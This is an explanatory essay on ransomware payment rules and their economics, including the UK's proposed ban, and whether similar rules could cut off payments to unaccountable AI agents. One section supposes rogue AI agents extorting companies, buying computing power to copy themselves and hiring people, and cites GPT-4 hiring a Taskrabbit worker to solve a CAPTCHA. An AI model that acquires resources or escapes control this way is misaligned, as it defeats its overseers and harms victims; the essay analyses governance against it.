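# Ransom payment bans and payment reporting as models for cutting off payments to AI agents

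## Ransom payments, AI agents and the rules that can stop money

Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock or steal a victim's data and then demand money for its return or for their silence. Because the criminals are after money, governments have turned to rules about ransom payments. Some governments only advise victims against paying, while others require victims to report what they paid or forbid certain victims from paying.

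AI agents are AI systems that take actions by themselves over many steps, and some can already buy, sell and pay. If an agent causes harm and nobody is held responsible, the law might still target the money it earns and spends, much as ransom rules target the money of gangs that police cannot arrest.

Ransomware victims pay large sums, though nobody knows the exact total. The fullest official count comes from FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other financial firms. Its *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) lists 4,194 incidents and more than $2.1 billion in payments over three years. The yearly total peaked at about $1.1 billion in 2023 and fell to about $734 million in 2024, when the median payment was $155,257. These figures leave out payments that financial firms didn't notice and include some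 that were only attempted.

### From intrusion to payment

*Mapping the Ransomware Payment Ecosystem* (Zoe Brammer, 2022), a study for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, divides ransomware crime into six steps: attack, negotiation, payment, disguising the funds, cashing out, and "resourcing", in which the gang spends its proceeds on new tools and people.

Attacks now often begin with a login. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) draws on the cases handled in the second quarter of 2026 by Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion. Attackers phoned employees while posing as the IT help desk, talked support staff into resetting passwords, or used stolen credentials. One group sent people dressed as technicians into law offices. Once inside, the attackers moved from machine to machine and copied files out, and Coveware saw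 each of these tactics in 76% of its cases. Fewer intrusions involved encryption.

A victim with locked systems pays for a decryption key and can otherwise restore from backups or rebuild from scratch, but a victim with stolen files pays for a promise to delete them, which it cannot check. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found data the gang had promised to delete. In June 2026 attackers stole customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid for their deletion, but a second criminal group was later found to have samples of the same data. Victims have learned not to rely on these promises, and nearly 80% of data-theft cases ended without a payment in the third quarter of 2026, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Across all kinds of attack, the victims who did pay that quarter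 paid a median of $400,000.

The demand arrives as a note, usually with directions to a website where the two sides can bargain. Of the reports to FinCEN that mention a communication channel, 67% name Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Many victims hire a response firm instead of bargaining themselves. The firm may investigate the intrusion, negotiate, restore the data, or do all of these, and some firms also process the payment. The American Prospect reports that such firms commonly charge for processing by the complexity of the transaction, and a larger ransom tends to need more labour and more compliance checks. Critics in the industry see a conflict of interest, because a firm can earn more from a larger payment while its negotiator's job is to reduce it.

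An insurer may also be involved. Most victims have no cyber insurance, Brammer notes, but when they do, the insurer can influence which response firm they hire and how they answer the attackers, and some insurers reimburse the ransom. The security company GuidePoint says that insured clients can decide differently from uninsured ones, but not by how much. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the company negotiated 29 cases in the third quarter of 2026 and that about six of those clients paid, which is too few to measure the difference reliably.

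A victim that decides to pay needs cryptocurrency, which few organizations keep. It sends money from its bank, by wire, clearing house or card, either to the response firm or directly to a cryptocurrency exchange. The exchange converts the money and deposits the coins in a wallet that belongs to the victim or the firm. The wallet's owner then sends them to an address the attackers supply. Bitcoin accounts for 97% of the transactions reported to FinCEN. The attackers overwhelmingly collect in "unhosted" wallets, whose owners hold the keys themselves, so there is no bank or exchange at the receiving end that can refuse the payment.

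The gang then splits the coins among its members and affiliates. It may run them through mixers, services that blend many users' coins to hide where each came from, before changing them into ordinary money at an exchange. FinCEN found that some attackers took a first payment and then made a higher demand.

### Five rules, and one that works differently

Rules about ransom payments come in five kinds. The mildest is voluntary advice. Officials urge victims not to pay, but a victim who pays anyway has broken no rule.

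Payment reporting requires victims to tell the government about a ransom payment after making it. They don't need permission to pay. A government can also require victims to report the attack itself, even if they refuse to pay.

Under an advance notice regime, a victim must report a ransom payment before making it, then wait. In the design described in the Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), the victim would declare an intention to pay and receive guidance while officials reviewed the payment. Officials could block it if the money might reach sanctioned criminals or break terrorist financing law. Otherwise, the choice would return to the victim. Alexander Martin's news report *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (2026) calls this a licence to pay. The Home Office avoided that idea and wrote that officials would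 not approve payments, presumably because the government does not want a record of approving a ransom. For a victim whose systems are down, the length of the wait may matter as much as the decision, and respondents asked the Home Office how long a decision would take.

A targeted ban forbids only some classes of victim from paying. The usual candidates are public bodies and critical infrastructure (services such as power, water, transport and health whose failure would endanger the public). Governments can combine rules. For example, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) pairs a targeted ban with a reporting duty for medium and large businesses. The fifth and strictest kind of rule bans everyone from paying.

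Sanctions law does not fit on this scale because it forbids payments according to who receives them. A government lists certain people and groups, and nobody under its jurisdiction may send them money without permission. In a country with no ransom ban, a company could lawfully pay one gang but commit an offence by paying another that used the same software and ransom note. *US federal officials remain intent on tracking ransomware activity*, a client note from the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, warns of the risk to anyone who makes or facilitates a payment to a sanctioned entity, which can include the victim's response firm and bank.

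These rules differ in what a person must know to obey them, and for AI agents, that difference matters more than which rules are stricter.

| Rule | Who carries the duty | What that person must know |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary advice | Nobody | Nothing |
| Payment reporting | The payer | That the payment was a ransom, and its details |
| Advance notice | The payer, who must wait; officials assess the recipient | That the payment it plans is a ransom |
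| Targeted ban | Payers in the listed classes | That the demand is for a ransom, and that the payer is in a listed class |
| Ban on all payers | Every payer | That the demand is for a ransom |
| Sanctions | The payer and anyone who facilitates | Who will receive the money |

A ransomware victim always knows that a payment would be a ransom, because the attackers have demanded a sum and threatened harm. The victim can therefore obey a ban on ransom payments without knowing who the attackers are. Sanctions law is harder to obey because it depends on the attackers' identity, which they take the most trouble to hide.

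### Duties on payers and duties on intermediaries

A legislature could put the same duties on intermediaries, which are businesses that move or store money for others, such as banks, card networks and exchanges. For example, it could forbid banks from processing ransom payments or require exchanges to report them.

In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Peter Denton argues that payment intermediaries are attractive for this purpose because they are few and already regulated. Denton works on payments at the Bank of England but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. Payments tend to concentrate in a few large institutions, which can observe and block transactions. The law already requires those institutions to identify their customers, watch for money laundering and enforce sanctions. In his view, such enforcement can work even if it is imperfect, provided that it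 adds enough friction to the behaviour it targets.

But an intermediary, unlike the victim, may not know that a payment is a ransom. To a bank, a customer wiring $155,000 to an exchange to pay a ransom looks the same as a customer buying Bitcoin as an investment. Brammer examined what each business in the payment chain could see. Banks and card companies may recognize a ransom if their customer tells them. Exchanges can see the wallet addresses and the type of coin, but need someone to supply the context. Some businesses in the chain may not know that they are handling a ransom.

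So intermediaries with a duty to stop banned payments need a way to recognize them. They might require customers to declare what a payment is for, although a customer intent on breaking the ban has reason to lie. They might check the receiving address against a list of wallets already linked to gangs, but a gang can avoid this by opening a new wallet. Or they might look for unusual patterns, such as a firm rushing to buy a large amount of cryptocurrency for the first time, which would sometimes mean stopping innocent customers.

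Unlike banks, response firms and insurers know that the payment is a ransom, and often which malware was used. A response firm may even send the coins itself. A rule that binds only "the victim" leaves their position unclear, and respondents to the Home Office asked how it intended to treat such payment facilitators.

### Agents that pay and get paid

The payments industry has spent years making sure that bots cannot pass for customers. Viggo Stenseth of SolvaPay argues in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Become the Next Payments Customer* (2026) that it will now have to accommodate software with authority to spend. Mastercard has partnered with OpenAI and Tencent to widen access to buying by agents, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto's Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes how agents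 increasingly pay for digital services in cryptocurrency. Some of the payment methods open to them, including stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar), need no bank account.

Most of this is ordinary commerce with a person behind it. Denton recounts how a *Washington Post* journalist's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first. The agent malfunctioned, but it was clear whose agent it was.

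The harder cases involve unidentified AI agents and rogue AIs. An agent is unidentified if neither the other party nor an intermediary can trace it to a person or firm that is accountable for it. A rogue AI is an agent running outside the control of any person or organization entitled to stop it. An agent can be both, but the categories are distinct. A fraudster may hide behind an agent while keeping it under close control, which makes it unidentified but not rogue. A rogue AI using a stolen identity would look to a bank like an identified customer.

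Under the proposal tested here, the law would forbid payments to or from AI agents that no person or firm answers for, or would at least require anyone who makes, receives or carries such a payment to report it.

Payments "to or from" AI agents include transactions that have little in common. A payment to an agent may be extortion, as when an agent breaks into a company, copies its files and demands money. The company is then in the same position as any other ransomware victim, and an ordinary ransom ban would cover the payment without mentioning AI. A rule specific to agents would be harder for the company to follow, because it would have to work out whether a human or a machine had written the ransom note.

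An agent could also earn money by working, for example by selling computer code or translations under a human-sounding name to customers who are happy with the work. A ban would require these customers to find out who they are paying, but they have no particular reason to wonder, because nobody has threatened them and they have lost nothing.

Unlike an extortionist, an AI agent makes the payments rather than receiving them. Denton suggests that an agent might use money to hire people for tasks it cannot do, buy computing power on which to copy itself, or advertise to influence what the public thinks of AI. He notes that in 2023 the model GPT-4 hired a worker through Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. A legal duty on the payer binds no one if nobody is responsible for the agent, so the duty has to fall on the seller who takes the money or the intermediary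 that carries it.

Ransom rules have no close equivalent to this. A gang also spends its takings on malware, staff and infrastructure, in the last of Brammer's six steps, but all five kinds of ransom rule act earlier, when the victim pays.

A ransomware victim learns from the ransom note what the payment is for, but a seller of computing power gets no such notice about its customer. The seller would have to know both that the customer is an agent and that nobody is responsible for it, and it is hard to establish that nobody is responsible. Denton suggests, among other controls, compulsory registration of the wallets that agents use. An intermediary could then check a payment against a register, at least for agents whose owners had registered them. A payment from an agent's unregistered wallet would look the same as one from a person's.

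## Do payment bans deter attackers?

Supporters of payment bans treat ransomware as a business that a law can make unprofitable. Their argument has five premises:

1. Attackers want money.
2. Each payment funds and encourages further attacks, so a victim who pays helps itself and harms others.
3. Victims will obey a ban.
4. Attackers can tell whom the ban covers.
5. Attackers who can no longer collect ransoms will stop, instead of changing their methods or their targets.

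If a ban covers everyone in a country, attackers can tell that it applies to a victim just by knowing where the victim is, whereas they need to know much more about the victim to tell whether a targeted ban applies.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack costs $20,000 to carry out, 25% of victims pay, and the ransom is $400,000. An attack then brings in $100,000 on average, for an expected profit of $80,000.

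If a legislature bans all ransom payments and half of the would-be payers obey, 12.5% of victims still pay and the attacker's expected profit is $30,000. If 80% obey, 5% of victims still pay and the attacker breaks even, so the ban makes attacks unprofitable only if more than 80% obey.

That threshold depends on the cost of an attack and the size of the ransom. Obedience would have to exceed 95% if attacks cost only $5,000, or 90% if the ransom doubled instead. But criminals may quit while they are still making money. An attacker who could earn $30,000 from another crime with the same effort would switch once the ban stopped more than half of the victims who would otherwise pay.

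A targeted ban, by contrast, may not deter attacks even on the victims it covers. Suppose it covers 20% of potential victims, and 90% of the would-be payers among them obey. An attack on a covered victim now brings in $10,000 on average, a loss of $10,000 after costs. An attack on anyone else still earns a profit of $80,000. If attackers can't tell the two groups apart, their average profit falls only to $62,000, so they still have good reason to attack everyone. The covered victims suffer as many attacks as before, and most of those who would have paid to end an attack no longer do.

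If attackers can tell which victims a ban covers, they skip them. That protects the covered group, but the attackers still make $80,000 from each attack as long as they can find enough other targets. This shift of attacks from covered to uncovered victims is called displacement.

### How low payments would have to fall

*Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (Galinkin, 2021) makes much the same calculation with estimates from real attacks. It compares an attack to a lottery ticket. The attacker pays *c* for a chance *p* of winning a ransom *x*, so the expected profit is *px* − *c*, and attacks are worth repeating as long as *px* is larger than *c*.

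He estimated that an attack cost $4,200, with $3,000 for the ransomware, $400 for access to machines and $800 for a program to install it. Surveys suggested that 54% of attacks succeeded in encrypting data and that 56% of victims then paid, so about 30% of attacks ended in a payment. Average payments ranged from $170,404 to $312,493, depending on the source. Even at the lower figure, the average profit per attack was about $47,000.

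The share of successful attacks that end in a payment would have to fall from 56% to between 2.5% and 4.6% for that profit to disappear. For a ban to achieve this alone, between 92% and 96% of would-be payers would have to obey it.

Galinkin expects attackers to leave earlier, partly because of the police. He calculates that halving the payment rate would reduce the profit to between $21,565 and $43,049, about what a software engineer could earn in Europe. But this compares the profit from a single attack with a year's salary, so it is weak evidence that halving the rate would be enough to make attackers leave.

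The model leaves out arrests and seizures, and it assumes that attackers ignore what victims do. It also treats the cost of an attack as fixed. Galinkin notes that most sellers of ready-made ransomware take a percentage of the ransom instead of a flat fee. Attackers on a percentage deal owe the seller nothing when a victim refuses to pay, so refusals hurt them less than the model implies.

### Do attackers want money?

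Most ransomware attackers need the ransom, but some do not. *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (Fang, Xu and Zhao, 2020) distinguishes "genuine" attackers, who release the files after payment, from "fake" ones, whose main business is something else. Its example is Reveton, a family of malware that locked computers and demanded a ransom while also using the machines to mine Bitcoin or steal Bitcoin wallets. A ban on ransom payments would not stop the income from mining and theft.

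Others want attention as well as money. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), from Veeam, the data-backup company that owns Coveware, notes that lone attackers and very small groups can be seeking notoriety or pursuing a political cause. Attackers of this size accounted for 17% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, up from 13% in the first. Established gangs also have mixed motives. In September 2026, the group ShinyHunters reportedly broke into the website of a rival gang, Cl0p, and demanded a payment and a public apology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*).

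These are exceptions. The first premise is the safest of the five, provided that "money" doesn't mean only ransoms.

### Does one victim's payment harm others?

A ransom payment can harm other victims by giving the gang money for tools and people, and by showing the gang and its rivals that attacks are profitable. Neither harm falls on the victim who is deciding whether to pay.

*On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models a closely related problem using game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In the model, organizations choose how much effort to put into backups, while an attacker chooses how hard to attack and how much to demand. An organization that falls victim pays only if *r* ≤ *L*/*b*, where *r* is the ransom, *L* is the cost of losing the data permanently and *b* is the backup effort. Doubling the backup effort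 therefore halves the largest ransom a victim will pay.

In the model, which had 100 identical organizations, very cheap backups led every organization to make enough of them that attacks were unprofitable, so the attacker stayed away. At a moderate price, each organization cut back on backups, which made attacks profitable. All of them would have been better off if they had all kept up their backups, but no organization could deter the attacker alone. When backups cost still more, deterrence was no longer worth the expense, even for the group as a whole.

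Supporters of a ban argue that victims who pay ransoms each do what is best for themselves but together keep the attacker in business. Laszka and colleagues ask whether to penalize organizations that pay, and note the moral dilemma when the victim is a hospital or a power plant.

However, they did not model a ban, and they assumed a single rational attacker who profits only from locking up data, not from threatening to publish it. Fang and colleagues used a model in which the attacker and victim are each unsure what the other is like, and found that backups are not always worth their cost to the victim.

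Some evidence suggests that paying does not help the payer, which would further strengthen the argument for a ban. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) reports a finding by the security company Proofpoint that 22% of British organizations that paid faced further extortion. An earlier edition of Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, on the last quarter of 2025, cites a company survey in which 69% of payers reported more than one attack and only 10% recovered more than 90% of their data. Neither source compares payers with similar victims who refused. Organizations with weak security may be more likely both to pay and to be attacked again, so paying may not cause the repeat attacks.

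### Evidence from kidnapping

Governments have long tried to stop ransom payments to kidnappers. The United States and the United Kingdom refuse to pay terrorists who take hostages. Laszka and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler, which used data on terrorist kidnappings and found that negotiation and concessions encouraged substantially more of them. Their study is the closest evidence for the claim that one payment harms later victims.

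Whether refusing to pay ransoms protects a country's citizens from kidnapping remains in dispute. Testing this would require comparing kidnappings of Americans and Britons, whose governments refuse to pay ransoms, with those of other nationalities, and allowing for how many of each work in dangerous places. Kidnappers may not know a hostage's nationality until after the capture. Even if a government won't pay, a terrorist group can use the hostage for publicity or to bargain for prisoners. A ransomware gang has fewer uses for a victim who refuses to pay.

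Italy is a closer parallel because its kidnappers were criminals after money. In 1991 it passed a law to freeze the assets of victims' families. A freeze makes the money hard to reach even for a family determined to pay, so it depends less on the payer's obedience than a simple ban does.

The 'ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, did stop kidnapping people for ransom. Common explanations are the asset freeze and the appeal of the drug trade, but the state was also threatening the gangs with military action and prison, and kidnapping had become an electoral issue. So the change can't be credited to the freeze alone. If the drug trade drew gangs away, that fits the invented example, where criminals may leave before profits reach zero if they have a better alternative.

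Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of Marginal Deterrence*, examined kidnappings in Italy between 1960 and 2012 and found that a larger share ended in death when the sentence for kidnapping rose. Their explanation is that a longer sentence narrowed the gap between the punishments for kidnapping and murder, so a kidnapper had less to lose by killing the hostage. The study concerns the punishment of kidnappers and doesn't measure the effect of the asset freeze, but it is a reason not to assume that offenders will simply stop when a crime becomes less attractive.

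The Italian case also differs from ransomware because kidnappers have to operate locally. They need a hideout, local help and a hostage within reach, while a ransomware gang that can no longer collect from victims in one country can attack victims in another the same day.

### Would victims obey?

Many victims who still pay have strong reasons. Veeam attributes two-thirds of decisions to pay to backups that were unavailable when needed. Many of these organizations had made backups, but the settings had drifted over time or nobody had tested them. As better-prepared victims stop paying of their own accord, the victims a ban would need to deter are increasingly those with no good alternative.

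Executives also compare the cost of paying with the cost of refusing. In 2023 two casino companies suffered attacks within days of each other. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days. Ray Umerley, Coveware's security chief, says clients still bring up the comparison, although the attackers stole different data and disrupted different systems. An executive who ignores those differences will think paying saves $85 million. If the chance of getting caught were one in ten, a fine would have to exceed $850 million to outweigh that saving.

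Compliance with a payment ban could be much higher than a calculation about fines would suggest, because companies usually consider more than the fine. Directors also worry about prosecution and their reputations. The banks, exchanges and response firms that handle a payment have their own licences or businesses to protect, so compliance could be higher still if the ban also binds them.

Secrecy makes a payment ban harder to enforce. A victim who pays to keep stolen files private is also paying to keep the attack private, so there may be no public sign of the attack. Such payments can still come to light. In 2026 someone leaked the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats, and Coveware reports that the chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents quiet.

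Someone other than the victim may pay the ransom. Some attackers contact the victim's customers to increase the pressure, and Umerley has seen larger organizations help fund a smaller supplier's ransom. A targeted ban that covers the supplier but not its customers would still allow those customers to pay.

Public bodies may be the easiest victims to hold to a ban, since they have audited budgets and answer to other parts of government. Without a ban, they often pay. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that 72% of state and local government victims paid, compared with 48% of all victims with encrypted data. North Carolina and Florida forbid their public bodies to pay ransoms, but the survey covers 17 countries and cannot show whether they comply.

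### Can attackers tell who is covered?

Whether payment bans deter attackers depends on how attackers choose their victims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* quotes the cryptocurrency-tracing company Chainalysis describing them as "highly opportunistic". They look for exposed services and newly discovered flaws, and attack whoever has them. Such an attacker may learn the victim's name only after getting in.

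A targeted ban deters little once the attacker has broken in. In the invented example, a victim covered by the ban is not worth attacking at the outset, because the expected ransom is $10,000 and the attack costs $20,000. But once the attacker has spent most of that $20,000 on the break-in, even a small chance of a ransom is worth pursuing, because sending a demand costs almost nothing.

But not all attackers work like this. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a market split between high-volume attacks on mid-sized companies and expensive, targeted intrusions into large ones. Coveware estimates that 99% of the market was once purely opportunistic, but some groups now choose their targets. The Silent Ransom group, for example, concentrates on law firms and insurers. Its members study the profile pages on a law firm's website, then phone and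 email senior partners with a story tailored to each one.

A gang that does this much research could easily avoid the obvious covered victims, such as city councils and public hospitals. Private companies that run critical infrastructure are harder to identify, particularly in the UK, which has not published its list of covered operators. This secrecy makes it harder for gangs to redirect their attacks towards uncovered companies, but it also stops the listed companies from benefiting from deterrence.

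Laszka and colleagues' model gives some support for displacement. When they divided organizations into two groups and raised the cost of data loss in one, its members became willing to pay more. The attacker shifted effort towards that group, and the other group was better off. They found this effect strongest where attackers can focus their efforts, as with emails written for a particular victim. A ban covering only one group would make its members less willing to pay and so send attacks to the other.

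In the model, a partial ban can also raise the ransom for organizations it doesn't cover, because the attacker demands the same amount from everyone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all organizations would pay up to $100,000 and the other half up to $150,000. The attacker earns more by demanding $100,000 from everyone than by demanding $150,000 and collecting from only half. If a ban then stops the first half from paying, the attacker's best demand rises to $150,000, and the organizations outside the ban face both more attacks and higher ransoms. Real gangs bargain with each victim and often demand what they think it can pay, so this effect would probably be smaller in practice.

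### Payment rates fell without a general ban

Coveware's annual averages, published by Veeam, show that the share of victims who paid a ransom fell every year from 2019 to 2025: 77%, 70%, 49%, 41%, 37%, 30% and 24%. The rate reached a record low of 19% in the second quarter of 2026. It rose slightly in the third quarter, which Coveware considers normal variation.

Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that Chainalysis's figures also fell, gradually until 2024 and then by more than half in a single year. Coveware's rate fell by only six percentage points in that year, so the two companies are probably not measuring the same thing. Other sources disagree about the direction of the trend. Sim, in *24% of Ransomware Victims End Up Paying Out*, reports that the security consultancy S-RM saw an increase in 2025.

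| Source | Whose payments | Earlier share paying | Latest share paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veeam | Victims in Coveware's cases | 77% in 2019 | 19% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Computing | Victims tracked by Chainalysis | 79% in 2022; 64% in 2024 | 29% in 2025 |
| Hinton | GuidePoint's negotiation clients | 50% of 18 cases in the third quarter of 2025 | 21% of 29 cases in the third quarter of 2026 |
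| Sim | Ransomware victims in S-RM's cases | 14% in 2024 | 24% in 2025 |
| Sophos | Surveyed victims with encrypted data | Close to the latest figure, on average over four years | 48% in 2026 |
| SC Media | Extorted organizations in Proofpoint's data | Not given | 54% worldwide and 58% in Britain in 2026 |

Part of the gap between Coveware's figure of about 20% and Sophos's of about 50% comes from whom each company counts. Sophos counts only victims whose data the attackers encrypted, who have more reason to pay than victims facing only a leak. Coveware counts both, and 15% of its clients who suffered only data theft paid in the second quarter of 2026. The methods also differ, since Sophos commissioned a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders, while Coveware reports on its own clients' cases, which Veeam says are not a representative sample.

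All of these companies sell products or services related to ransomware. Coveware sells help with negotiation and recovery, and its parent sells backups, so it benefits when executives believe that a well-prepared company can refuse to pay. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, and GuidePoint, Proofpoint and Sophos sell security. The decline in payment among Coveware's own cases is hard to dismiss as marketing, since it is large and has continued for seven years, but the exact share of all victims who pay is much less certain.

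The fall happened without a general ban. Veeam attributes it to better backups, more practice at handling breaches, pressure from regulators and insurers, and distrust of promises to delete stolen data. If Veeam is right, governments can reduce payments considerably by helping victims recover and by publicizing cases where attackers broke those promises. A ban would add to an existing trend, so researchers would find it hard to isolate the ban's effect.

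The decline is also a rough test of what a ban might achieve. The share of victims who paid fell from 77% to 19%, so three in four of those who would once have paid no longer do. A universal ban would bring the same change if 75% of would-be payers obeyed it, which is close to the 80% threshold in the invented example.

Yet attackers' expected income per case has risen even as fewer victims pay. At the start of 2019, 85% of Coveware's clients paid, and the average payment was $12,762. In the last quarter of 2025, 20% paid, and the average was $591,988. The expected income from a case therefore rose from about $11,000 to about $118,000, nearly eleven times as much. Part of this increase reflects a move towards larger victims. But the invented example and Galinkin's model both assume that the ransom stays the same as fewer victims pay, whereas the average payment here rose sharply.

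Global ransom payments have also been slow to fall. Chainalysis counted about $820 million in payments for 2025, 8% less than the $892 million it now gives for 2024. It expects the 2025 total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments, which would erase the decline, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million. The median payment rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025.

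Earlier falls in ransom payments did not last. IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story* reports that payments dropped by $416 million in 2022, to $567 million, then almost doubled to a record in 2023. TechTarget reports that Chainalysis attributed much of the 2024 fall to police action against the largest gangs.

### Did attackers stop?

Payment bans do not deter attackers by the usual measure, the number of victims that ransomware groups list on their leak sites. The groups listed 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, the most the security company Check Point has ever counted. Pogorelec reports that 117 groups claimed at least one victim, up from 91 in the previous quarter, and that 42 of them had never appeared before. The ten busiest groups accounted for 49% of the victims, down from 71% at the start of the year.

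This measure is flawed because gangs use leak sites to pressure victims and punish those who refuse to pay. A victim who pays quickly may never appear on one, so the lists can grow when fewer victims pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same. Gangs also exaggerate. One group, DeadLock, listed most of its victims in a single batch, apparently of old cases.

Still, the 50% rise in claimed attacks in 2025 is too large for refusals alone to explain. If Coveware's figures are a guide, the share of victims who refused to pay rose only from about 70% to 76%, which could account for less than a fifth of the increase. Chainalysis reports a much steeper fall in payment rates, which would explain far more, but only if its 2024 and 2025 figures are comparable.

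One explanation for continued growth is that attacks have become cheaper. Payments per claimed attack, calculated from Chainalysis's figures, fell by at least a third in 2025, but attackers will accept less from each victim if each victim costs less to reach. Proofpoint finds that criminals increasingly use AI to write convincing phishing emails and research their targets. Stealing files also takes less work than encrypting a whole network. As in the invented example, when attacks cost less, a larger share of victims must obey a ban for it to deter attackers.

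Attackers have also adapted to victims' defences. When organizations improved their backups, gangs turned to stealing data, which backups cannot undo. Now that fewer victims pay to keep stolen data private, Coveware expects some groups to return to encryption. Some attackers get into a network, quietly reduce how often it makes backups, and wait until the older copies have expired before they launch the attack.

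The closest test of what happens when victims stop paying comes from the gang Cl0p, which specialized in finding flaws in file-transfer software and stealing data from many of the software's users at once. Coveware's *why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) reports that in early 2023 the gang hit between 100 and 150 organizations through a product called GoAnywhere, and close to 20% paid. A few months later it hit between 2,000 and 3,000 through another product, MOVEit, and about 2.5% paid. In 2024 it attacked several hundred through a third, Cleo, and Coveware recorded no payments.

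Between Cl0p's GoAnywhere and MOVEit campaigns, the payment rate fell by seven-eighths, but the number of payers probably rose, from 20–30 to 50–75. Cl0p made up for the lower rate by attacking more organizations. That stopped working in the Cleo campaign, but the gang went on to attack users of Oracle's business software, although a supporter of bans would have expected it to give up.

The gang may have hoped that Oracle's customers had more sensitive data to protect. It may also have had enough money to withstand a failed campaign, since its first campaign of this kind, in 2021, reportedly brought in tens of millions of dollars. A ban might therefore have to keep payments near zero for several years before gangs with savings gave up, and during those years their victims would suffer the consequences of refusing to pay.

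## The United Kingdom's ban for public bodies and critical infrastructure

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. It would also require medium and large organizations to report ransomware attacks, but organizations outside the ban could still pay. The government had first proposed a ban almost two years earlier, in a package that included an advance notice regime and possibly a duty on every victim to report. It had dropped both of those measures by December 2026, and the remaining ones are not yet law.

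### The proposals of January 2025

The British government already barred its central departments from paying ransoms with public money. The Home Office's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), a consultation paper open for comment from 14 January to 8 April 2025, contained three proposals that went much further.

The first was a targeted ban that would apply to the whole public sector, including councils and schools, and to owners and operators of critical infrastructure that answer to a regulator or similar authority. The UK counts thirteen infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, health, transport, food, finance, communications, chemicals and space. The Home Office asked whether the ban should extend to essential suppliers, and whether breaking it should be a crime or a civil matter.

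The second proposal would require everyone outside the ban to notify the government before paying a ransom. The Home Office wanted to block payments to sanctioned groups and discuss alternatives with other victims before they paid. It also wanted to learn who was paying whom, and how much, because the police had incomplete information.

The third proposal would require victims to report attacks even if they did not intend to pay, with a first report due within 72 hours and a fuller one within 28 days. The Home Office left open whether this should apply to all victims or only those above a certain size. It had especially little information about organizations that restore their systems quickly from backups, since they never have to consider a ransom and have little reason to contact anyone. Its research with victims found that some businesses didn't report attacks because they were embarrassed,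 while others assumed that reporting was only for those who needed help.

The Home Office targeted ransom payments because it could not reach most of the attackers, who work largely from Russia and other countries that don't routinely cooperate with British police. The National Crime Agency had led the takedown of the ransomware group LockBit, but the Home Office doubted that police work alone would be enough.

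It also had recent evidence of the harm. In June 2024 attackers hit a pathology service run jointly by the National Health Service (NHS) and a private company. Two London hospital trusts had to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. The question about suppliers matters because, as this case shows, attackers can disrupt a hospital without breaking into it.

The Home Office justified the targeted ban by arguing that gangs had to know they would make no money from attacking essential services. It cited the LockBit investigation as evidence that attacks that bring no payment do not appeal to criminals, but gave no figures.

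### Who answered, and what they wanted

The Home Office published its response on 22 July 2025. It had received 273 submissions, but its percentages cover only the 233 that followed the survey form. The other 40 were letters and emails. The longer ones came mainly from financial, insurance and membership bodies, so the percentages leave out many of the organizations that would process or insure ransom payments.

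The respondents were also self-selected, and the Home Office warned that the results do not fully represent the public or organizations in general. Of the 233 respondents, 57% answered for an organization and 39% as individuals.

| Proposal | All respondents | Individuals | Organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted ban | 72% for, 23% against | 81% for | 65% for |
| Advance notice for everyone outside the ban | 47% for, 44% against | 64% for | 36% for |
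| Compulsory reporting of attacks by everyone | 63% for | 73% for | 55% for |

Organizations supported all three less than individuals did, perhaps because they expected to do most of the compliance work. The gap was widest for advance notice, which only about a third of organizations supported. Overall, advance notice led by three percentage points, or about seven people.

Self-interest does not fully explain the responses, though, because respondents from public bodies and critical infrastructure, who would be unable to pay under the ban, supported it more than the others did (82% to 69%). They were also much more confident that it would deter attackers (79% to 54%). Judging by the percentages, this group had only about 55 members, so either lead would have disappeared if about 15 of them had answered differently. Some may also have worked for bodies that already refused to pay, in which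 case a ban would change little for them.

Far fewer respondents supported a wider ban. A quarter wanted to ban everyone from paying ransoms, another quarter wanted to widen the targeted ban in some other way, and 37% supported neither. However, 62% wanted the targeted ban to include suppliers, while 27% did not.

Respondents disliked narrower versions of advance notice even more than the version that covered everyone. Between 48% and 53% opposed each of the three alternatives, which would have exempted individuals, victims below some threshold, or both. Many of those who explained their answers expected gangs to attack whoever fell below the threshold, or to adjust their demands to fit it.

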